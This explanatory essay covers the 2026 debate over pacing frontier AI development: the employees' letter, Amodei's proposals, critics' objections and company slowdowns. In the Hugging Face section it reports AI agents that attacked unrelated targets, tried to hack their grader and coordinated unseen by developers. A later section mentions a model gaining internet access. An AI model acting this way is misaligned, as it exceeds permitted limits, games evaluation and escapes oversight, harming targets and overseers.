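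A harder problem for d/acc is that general-purpose AI helps attackers as well as defenders. An air filter is purely defensive, but a model that can find a flaw in a program for its owner can also find it for a thief. In the summer of 2026, supporters of open-weight models argued in an open letter that defenders could use the models too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* replies that attackers generally have the advantage, though this is more clearly true of engineered viruses than of software flaws, which developers can repair quickly. D/acc is therefore a good guide to what people should build with AI, but a weaker guide to how fast companies should build more powerful general models.

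In March 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism. Both fear that a government or a few companies will control AI, and both want powerful technology to be widely available. But Verdon trusts competition among many AI systems to keep people safe, while Buterin thinks that spreading power is not enough where attacking is easier than defending. Buterin also objects that competing AI systems could still collectively take control from humans. Verdon's best reply is that officials are poor judges of which technologies are defensive, and would probably favour whatever protected their own power.

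### The Hugging Face break-in and the letter of 28 July

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their work. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) adds that for months OpenAI had trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the break-in.

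Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. OpenAI's own mistakes helped make the attack possible, so the incident does not show that AI will escape from careful developers. But the agents cooperated without their developer noticing, which weakens the argument that companies can fix problems as they appear.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it. Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted tools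 for slowing AI if it ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day. A copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows that 867 gave their names and 267 remained anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found 546 signatories among 5,567 people at Anthropic (9.8 per cent), 350 among 10,473 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 among 10,219 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9 per cent). LinkedIn's numbers are rough, but most staff had clearly not signed.

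Senior researchers were more willing to sign than these percentages suggest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did Amodei and several other Anthropic founders. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, although Zuckerberg opposed pacing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

Careful wording helped the organisers get so many signatures. The Decoder notes that the signatories disagree with one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who posts as "viemccoy" promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the letter was far too mild. He compared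 it to a warning from engineers who fear that a bridge will collapse but begin by praising the commutes it could provide. Mowshowitz accepts some of this criticism but thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter is good evidence that many people building AI want the ability to slow it down, but much weaker evidence that they want to slow it down now.

### Amodei's three steps

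Pachocki went further in September, saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards.

On 12 September, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amodei had published his own plan. In January he had thought a substantial slowdown was untenable, but he gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a badly aligned AI swarm might do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause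 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps.

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
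3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out attacks in any serious way. Studying them to make later models safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He said current models do have the faults that researchers need to study, and he thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. His position resembles Nick Bostrom's advice to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause, although Amodei wanted to slow progress rather than halt it.

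Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who head other large AI companies, also supported the call. This was a major change for people who had spent years racing one another, but a company gives up little by supporting a collective slowdown that no one yet enforces.

The political scientist David Karpf doubted that anyone would. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that banks obey supervisors because the government can punish them severely. An evaluator invited in by Anthropic has no such power. Amodei partly answered this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, by proposing that the law require embedded evaluators. His outline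 for a law also includes risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of Amodei's plans to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

### An optimist's case for going slower

Amodei has personal reasons to dislike delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. He expects AI to cure most major diseases. People who share his hopes can favour delay if they think it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the lives lost by waiting. In the simplest case, the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay is less than one percentage point.

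Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later joined OpenAI, signed the letter without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. He thinks AI will probably go extraordinarily well if people use "moderate prudence", and that it would be negligent not to have a plan. He considers the real pessimists to be those who think humanity can't manage that much care. Mowshowitz replies that Ball expects a milder superintelligence than many researchers do, and that moderate prudence would not be enough for a stronger one.

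Another OpenAI employee, known online as "roon", has a large following among AI enthusiasts. He takes the idea of a singularity seriously enough to have joked that he is a "religious fanatic", and he wrote that "the planet only gets to go through a machine intelligence singularity once". If that is true, people cannot learn from a failed attempt the way they learned from the crashes of early jet airliners. Viemccoy told his accelerationist followers that he still favoured eliminating death and disease.

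The writer Venkatesh Rao presented pacing as a way to go faster. The subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", a variation on a soldiers' saying that careful movements save time. Rao is critical of effective altruism, and wrote that same week that its promise to solve AI safety meant "Now we have two problems." The German nuclear closures that Verdon complains about offer some support for Rao's slogan, because the government decided on them after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. An AI disaster could likewise lead to much harsher limits than an early slowdown would require. But precautionary rules can also last for decades.

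### Why other optimists refused

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, analysed the letter in an article for the blog Noahpinion and found three implicit claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that building a way to slow progress is a good response. Opponents reject different claims, so an argument that answers one opponent may not convince another.

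#### The danger is overstated

Yann LeCun has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence just by getting bigger. If he is right, today's methods are unlikely to start runaway self-improvement, and governments would be slowing useful products to prevent an imaginary problem. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, also argues that one isn't imminent. These doubts about Amodei's first concern are reasonable, but his second remains, because the agents at Hugging Face did not need to be superintelligent to break in.

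Huang also thinks that Amodei exaggerates. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that the way to make it safe was to develop it openly. Openness does help outsiders find faults, but a long slowdown could cost Nvidia a lot of money.

#### Companies can slow down by themselves

David Sacks told companies that wanted to slow down to "go ahead", but said they should not form a "cartel", a group of competitors that agree to limit supply. A company that considers its own research dangerous can stop without anyone's permission. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders told them to keep the promises their companies had already made. He quoted a 2023 Anthropic commitment to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and similar promises that Meta and OpenAI made in 2025.

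Sacks has some support from AI safety researchers. Geoffrey Irving, for example, argues that the danger is now great enough for each company to stop alone, and that if one did, others would find it easier to follow. But the letter's signatories worried about what would happen if the others didn't follow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

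#### Pacing would protect the leading companies

*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) accepts that calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues that a slowdown would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Each new model is expensive to train, and a company could earn more from its latest model if rivals did not immediately supersede it. Karpf, who would welcome stronger regulation, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

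Zuckerberg's opposition fits his earlier argument that companies should give superintelligence to individuals instead of controlling it centrally. A few companies that agree on how fast everyone may develop AI could also decide which rivals may catch up. This is the best argument against letting companies set the pace. It is weaker against a public regulator that limits only the leading companies, because slowing them makes them easier to overtake.

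#### China would not wait

Vinod Khosla wrote in 2024 that China was a much larger risk than a sentient AI that destroys humanity. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, an American slowdown could give them the lead without making the world safer. President Trump, who also wants to beat China, attacked the opponents of AI in mid-September, but he signed the voluntary safety accord two weeks later.

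Amodei shares the fear of China, and wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips so that democracies have room to slow down. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with, since many other countries would follow. The two governments took a small step in September by agreeing to set up a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it does not show either government how fast the other's laboratories are working, which an agreement on speed would require.

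### Is it really a disagreement about speed?

Mowshowitz thinks sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will advance. He says opponents of pacing want better chatbots, doctors and science soon, and that most signatories want the same but are trying to prevent far faster progress. Ball says this is true of him and most of the signatories he knows. The slowdown they want would be temporary, and progress would still be "much faster than even today's rate".

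The economist Samuel Hammond expects that once companies fully automate AI research, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will come at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. At that rate, a model would be at least 14 generations out of date by the end of a two-week safety test. Anyone who expects this has an obvious reason to want a way to slow development, which may seem like nothing more than a new bureaucracy to people who expect models to keep arriving months apart.

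Some evidence supports Mowshowitz. LeCun and Naam doubt that an intelligence explosion is near, and LeCun opposes pacing. Similarly, the academics Field and colleagues interviewed expected less explosive growth than laboratory staff did and worried less about it.

How fast people expect AI to progress only partly explains whether they favour slowing it. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that superintelligence was in sight, and Khosla expects AI to be able to do most of the work in most jobs, yet both opposed the slowdown. Their objections concern who would hold power if AI slowed down. Some disagreements are about values, so a better forecast would not settle them. The economist Robin Hanson is much less troubled than Mowshowitz by a future shaped by natural selection, and effective accelerationists do not insist that the future belong to humans.

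People can also agree about speed and disagree about where AI is going. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman engineers within a few years but will not become dramatically different in nature. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, likewise separates beliefs about AI's direction from beliefs about its speed and scale. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that debating an explosion is the wrong way to discuss safety, because a terrorist with a sufficiently capable model would be dangerous even if AI never improved again.

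Evidence from late 2026 shows that AI research has sped up, but by much less than Hammond predicts. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration, progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. After reading an outside investigation by the evaluation group METR, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably passed that point. Doubling the speed would shorten Hammond's three to six months to between six and 13 weeks, not to a day. But Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

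Since the two sides expect different things, they could in principle agree on a rule that slows AI only if progress passes a measured limit. Sceptics would expect the rule never to take effect, but they could still object that once a regulator exists, it tends to find reasons to use its powers.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers considered the leaders' public support for slowing AI an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. American antitrust law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less.

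Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The subscribers may find their case hard to prove, because public speeches alone are not an agreement and the companies later behaved very differently from one another. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the kind of cooperation Amodei proposed.

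Hammond suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives the companies some protection from antitrust claims. They could then share safety practices, pay for outside tests and coordinate delays under official supervision. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance could make safety talks less risky, but an agreement on speed is closer to what the law forbids and would probably need more than guidance.

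### What the companies have slowed

OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their work without waiting for a law.

| When | Company | What it slowed or paused |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
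| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | The start of its next model's main training, by at least six weeks |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve the next, for 14 days |

Axios reported OpenAI's August pause while the company was rewriting its safety rules. A second pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet the company's alignment standards. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

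Anthropic's 14-day wait is the first direct limit on recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. How much a wait slows progress depends on how quickly a company could otherwise build each generation. The table shows how many generations a company could produce in a year if each one needed the previous one's help from the start.

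| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A 14-day wait would hardly matter at an ordinary pace of progress, but it would prevent most of an explosion. With the longer waits, a slow-moving company would also lose up to half its model generations. In practice the loss would be smaller, because staff could keep working on the next model with the help of older ones.

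Other companies have not clearly slowed down. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, even though Hassabis had supported Amodei's call. The number of releases is an imperfect measure of progress, since a company can release small improvements often. It can also hold back a dangerous model while using it internally to speed up research, so a delayed release may protect the public without slowing progress at the frontier.

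A serious slowdown would therefore have to limit research as well as releases. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets supporters promise too much and opponents attack plans that nobody has proposed. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a specific plan in which companies would disclose how they use their computing power and independent auditors would check the figures. In one illustration, a company cuts the share of computing power used to make models more capable from 64 to 19 per cent, and uses most of the freed capacity to serve customers.

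This plan should appeal to optimists because it would make existing AI cheaper and more widely available while slowing the race to build the next model. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make superintelligence safe, and they want governments to use the time to agree on stronger limits.

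## What do critics say these beliefs hide, and how do defenders answer?

Many critics of techno-optimism ask where the belief came from, whom it suits and who pays for it. The answers may not show that the belief is false, because people can hold true beliefs for bad reasons. Other critics dispute factual claims, such as who gains when machines improve. If they are right, part of the belief is false.

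| Criticism | What it would show if right | Claim it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| The belief descends from eugenics | Why its followers prize intelligence so highly | None directly |
| It is a substitute religion | Why people hold it more firmly than the evidence allows | None directly |
| It suits people who profit from it | Why their word is weak evidence | None directly |
| Workers gain only when institutions force owners to share | Why AI might enrich only a few | That AI will make most people better off |
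| AI already harms people | Which costs optimists leave out | That faster is better, if the costs are large enough |
| Nobody asked the public | Why a correct forecast would not entitle companies to act alone | That companies should choose the speed |

### Do accelerationists and their opponents share a eugenic past?

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that accelerationists and the people who fear AI belong to one movement. They trace it to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity and try to bring about a good one. Cosmists hope to spread minds through the universe. Rationalists are an online community, founded by the AI researcher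 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to reason more accurately and worry a great deal about AI. Longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the 2024 paper in which Gebru and Torres made this case. Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have none. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to redesign people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley promoted the idea in a 1957 essay, and Globaia notes that he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

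The links from transhumanism to today's AI companies are easier to document. Torres points out in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* that Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky's institute later hired Ben Goertzel, who founded modern cosmism and popularised the term AGI. Goertzel had got the term from a former employee, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference that helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel.

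Gebru and Torres also argue that eugenic attitudes survive in these circles. They cite a preoccupation with IQ, racist statements by leading figures, and support for the political scientist Charles Murray, who has written about race and intelligence. One of the statements is a 1996 e-mail in which Nick Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised in 2023.

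This is good evidence that a small group of people with unusual ideas helped start the leading AI laboratories, but weaker evidence that those ideas drive the industry now. Google and Meta expect to make money from AI, so they would probably spend heavily on it today even if nobody had heard of transhumanism. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that Democratic politics is also influential among people who work on AI, but nobody includes it in the bundle.

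Critics of the label also say that it lumps opponents together. Torres answers by comparing Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development, with Guillaume Verdon, who wants no restrictions on it. In Torres's account, both hope that superintelligence will eventually fill the galaxy with conscious beings far more capable than humans. The main difference, Torres says, is that Yudkowsky wants those beings to share human values, so he would wait until researchers know how to ensure that. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* places accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart on an imagined map of ideologies five feet wide.

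How far apart Yudkowsky and Verdon are depends on which of their views are compared. Yudkowsky thinks Verdon's plan would kill everyone, and the two men are at opposite ends of the debate over AI policy. In 2026, the two sides' super PACs spent more than $70 million against each other.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares accelerationists and their opponents to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections, free speech and equal laws would be obvious to a medieval peasant. The two sides of the AI debate likewise agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label can help outsiders see these assumptions. But Brennan also thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to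 become posthuman.

Torres now says that a person must want to create a posthuman species to count as a "TESCREAList". That answers Brennan's complaint, but it also makes Torres's claim that all TESCREALists share this vision true by definition. The definition leaves open how many people in the industry qualify. Torres says nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, while one reader replied that the figure was more likely below 20 per cent of technology workers. Neither cited a survey. Vilaça (2026), writing in a bioethics journal, accuses Torres of a "fallacy of composition" (assuming that what is true of some members is true of the whole group) and of judging transhumanists by two texts by Bostrom.

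Even a complete history of where the beliefs came from could not show that they are false. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in AI systems. They do not reject correlation because of who invented it. If eugenic attitudes still affect what companies build, investigators can look for the effects directly in whom companies hire and what mistakes their models make.

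Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on the beliefs' ancestry. According to their abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test one whose uses nobody has defined. A defender can answer that testers can check a model for particular dangers, such as skill at making weapons, just as fire inspectors check a building without knowing what every tenant will do in it. Such checks work for dangers that testers have thought of, but they would have helped less with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents chose targets unrelated to their task. Gebru and Torres's argument therefore counts against building general systems as fast as possible.

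### Is it a religion?

The science journalist Adam Becker calls the optimists' creed "the ideology of technological salvation" in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Its followers expect an event that will either save or destroy humanity and, if all goes well, lead to endless life among the stars. Farrell (2025), reviewing the book in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, sees a precedent in alchemy. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II spent his realm's money searching for the Philosopher's Stone, which was supposed to turn metals into gold and prolong life. Farrell compares this to Dario Amodei's hopes that AI will transform materials science, cure most cancer and double the human lifespan.

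Believing something with religious fervour does not make it false. Farrell himself recalls the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which supplied the capital for modern industry. He thinks a similarly strange faith may have produced AI models that otherwise would have seemed too speculative to fund. Alchemy had useful results too. In 1669 Hennig Brand, a German alchemist, discovered phosphorus by boiling down urine in search of the Philosopher's Stone.

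Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in doing so. Amodei shares some of the critics' unease. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he complained that some AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and warned against treating practical goals in religious terms.

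A more useful test is whether believers make predictions that could fail, and many do. Kurzweil has forecast AGI by 2029, so by 2030 everyone can judge whether he was right, though people may still argue about the definition. Farrell's own doubts soon became outdated. In June 2025 he agreed with most members of a leading AI association that current methods would not soon lead to anything like self-improving AGI. By November 2026, Ajeya Cotra had concluded that AI had probably doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. That is closer to what believers expect than to what Farrell expected, though it isn't yet the runaway process they predict. But mind uploading has no comparable record of progress, and its supporters rarely set a date for it.

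Becker's factual objections bear more on whether the belief is true than the comparison with religion does. He insists that physical limits will constrain the future. If humanity's energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in about 1,350 years. After another 1,100 years, humanity would need the output of 100 billion Suns, roughly a galaxy's worth, although even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Growth in energy use at ordinary rates must therefore end fairly soon by historical standards. An optimist can reply that people may find ways to live better without using more energy, and that a limit more than a thousand years away is no reason to slow AI now. Both replies are reasonable, but an optimist who makes the first gives up Verdon's measure of progress.

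Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, is more concerned with who holds these beliefs than with whether they are odd. She used to ignore the beliefs as too bizarre to discuss, but changed her mind in 2025 because "the kooks are now in power". She thinks these people want to automate away human labour and replace democracy with rule by a few rich men. Her main example is Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX made the prospect of AGI a large part of its pitch to investors in June.

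Musk's conduct cannot establish what everyone in the industry wants. Even among e/acc's supporters, only a minority seemed content for AI to replace humanity. Maréchal is more persuasive about the influence of these beliefs on officials. She observes that officials take for granted that AI will transform everything and that people can only adapt, while politely ignoring the beliefs behind this conclusion. Farrell similarly reports from private conversations in Washington that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to begin improving itself soon. He says this was the main reason for denying China advanced chips. A government should want critics to challenge a forecast if it bases foreign policy on it.

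### Who profits from the belief?

Company heads who predict abundance are also raising money, and investors who oppose regulation own shares in the companies it would affect. Farrell notes that founders struggle to understand a criticism when their next funding round depends on not understanding it. He adds that most believers are probably not unusually hypocritical, because ordinary engineers and writers face less temptation.

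Self-interest is a reason to give someone's prediction little weight, but it is no reason to believe the opposite. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will end most disease within ten years, and a company head then predicts that it will. If it were true, he would be 95 per cent likely to say so, and if it were false, 90 per cent likely. His prediction should therefore raise your estimate only to about 21 per cent. A biologist with nothing to gain might be 60 per cent likely to say so if it were true and 10 per cent likely if it were false, so her prediction should raise your estimate from 20 to 60 per cent.

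Motives also matter less when outsiders can check a claim. Anthropic profits from its reputation in mathematics, but nobody needs to trust the company about the Riemann hypothesis, because volunteers confirmed the proof with their own software. Motives matter more when a company controls the evidence, and Farrell argues that the leading laboratories have a near monopoly on data about what the most advanced AI can do. He cites research by Ilan Strauss and colleagues suggesting that papers from Google DeepMind alone receive more citations than those from the four most influential universities combined.

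Critics apply the same suspicion to companies that warn about AI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* contends that warnings of extinction support the same picture of all-powerful AI as the boosters' promises. Gebru and Torres argue that talk of future catastrophe lets companies call themselves safety organisations while avoiding responsibility for present harm. A warning can be good advertising, and strict rules might protect a rich company from smaller rivals.

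But Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence long before companies sold chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks made modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Anthropic also hurt its own business by drawing attention to its models' hacking skills, since this helped alarm the government that took two of the models off the market in June 2026. A company that wanted only publicity could have found a less damaging way to get it.

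The critics have interests too, so dismissing every argument made by someone with an interest would rule out both sides. Becker sells books. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says the company fired her, which Google denies. She now runs DAIR, a research institute whose work depends on people sharing her concerns. Torres is a former longtermist who has fallen out with the movement. Brennan's defence of the movement appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

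### Who received the gains from earlier machines?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson criticize the optimists' account of history in *Power and Progress* (2023). They reject what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the idea that wages rise automatically when machines make workers more productive. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a day, and a new machine lets ten workers make the same number. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but if the factory cannot sell more chairs, the owner has no reason to hire an eleventh worker or raise the ten workers' pay. Wages rise only if the technology makes extra workers useful, or if workers have enough power to demand a share of the gains.

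Acemoglu and Johnson support this with examples from the past thousand years. In medieval England, better mills and ploughs enriched landlords and the Church more than peasants. After Eli Whitney invented a cotton-cleaning machine in 1793, cotton became very profitable, and the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. In Britain, most workers gained little from the first 60 years of industrialisation. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later gains largely to new kinds of work, trade unions and political reform.

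They also describe how a confident vision can mislead people who have no vote on it. After Ferdinand de Lesseps built the Suez Canal, he persuaded hundreds of thousands of French investors to fund a sea-level canal through Panama, and dismissed engineers who said it would need locks. About 22,000 people died, mostly of disease, before the company collapsed in 1889.

Defenders of markets can point out that British workers' gains began well before most working men could vote or trade unions were legally secure. Robert Allen estimates that real wages rose by 123 per cent between 1840 and 1900, while output per worker rose by 90 per cent. This suggests that much of the wage growth came from markets, once factories had enough machinery to need more workers. Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that protest and early factory laws had already changed how employers behaved.

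The dispute matters for AI because the market shares gains with workers only as long as employers need them. If AI can do the old jobs and most of the new ones, employers would need workers less, and workers would have to rely on taxes, unions or ownership for their share. Optimists who cite the long rise in wages as proof that AI will benefit everyone assume that the conditions behind that rise will last.

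Lu Zhoulai (2026), a professor at China's National Innovation Institute, goes further in a speech published as *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* ("AI acceleration may become the perfect detonation point for capitalism"). Railways and electricity took decades to build, which gave societies time to change their laws. Lu argues that a few American companies gained control of AI models, chips and data within years. He expects labour's share of income to keep shrinking until people cannot afford what the machines produce.

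Lu also describes three ways AI could keep poor countries in a dependence he calls digital colonialism. Free apps collect data from these countries' citizens without paying for it, local companies have to rent foreign chips and cloud computing, and rich countries write the technical standards, then charge others for meeting them. He is equally scornful of the universal basic income that some technology leaders propose. He calls it pseudo-socialism, in which the companies would keep everything that produces wealth and the public would receive a subsidy.

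Some of Lu's evidence is poor. He says every new AI job in the United States destroys dozens of old ones, but AI had not had a large effect on American employment by late 2026. His own figures also complicate the charge of monopoly. He puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 70 per cent, but says Chinese models supply more than half of the AI output that countries sell abroad. A company in Kenya that relies on a Chinese model still depends on a foreign supplier, unless the model is open-weight and the company can run its own copy. Lu's confidence that the Chinese state will manage these dangers also serves the interests of a Chinese national institute, just as optimism serves those of an investor.

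His point about ownership is harder to dismiss. Musk's "universal high income" would last only as long as the owners of the machines, or a government able to tax them, chose to pay it. Defenders can reply that democracies have for more than a century paid pensions to people who no longer work. But pensioners receive that money partly because politicians need their votes.

### Who pays now, and who was asked?

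AI companies depend on workers whom their customers rarely see. In 2021 and 2022, a contractor for OpenAI paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. OpenAI paid the contractor $12.50 for each hour of work. Gebru told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with "no humans involved", and that this helps hide how the industry works. A defender can say that the workers chose these jobs, but better pay and counselling would have cost OpenAI very little. The harm is therefore more a reason to treat workers properly than to stop building AI.

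Energy use is a larger problem, although some complaints exaggerate it. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected the figure to more than double by 2030. Chatting accounts for little of this, and training models and running agents use far more. OpenAI reported about 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in 2025. At Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours each, they would use about 0.3 terawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what data centres used in 2024.

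The burden falls unevenly. Musk's company xAI powered its first data centre in Memphis partly with gas turbines, which it installed before the county had granted permits. The company said the turbines were temporary and needed no permit. They stood close to mostly black neighbourhoods that already had polluted air. Whether or not the turbines were legal, residents breathed the exhaust while the benefits went mainly to people elsewhere.

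Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan thinks critics like Torres ignore the harm that would come from stopping. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, while today 96 per cent do, and that ending innovation would also hurt disabled people and premature babies, who often depend on machines to live.

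This is a strong answer to Torres but not to Gebru, who wants researchers to build systems with a clear purpose. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues for pursuing many specific goals and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them. This approach has some support, since specialised models produced the better hurricane and monsoon forecasts, which have helped ordinary people more than any famous proof has. But general models proved the theorems and can write whole programs, so a field that built only specialised tools would give up a great deal.

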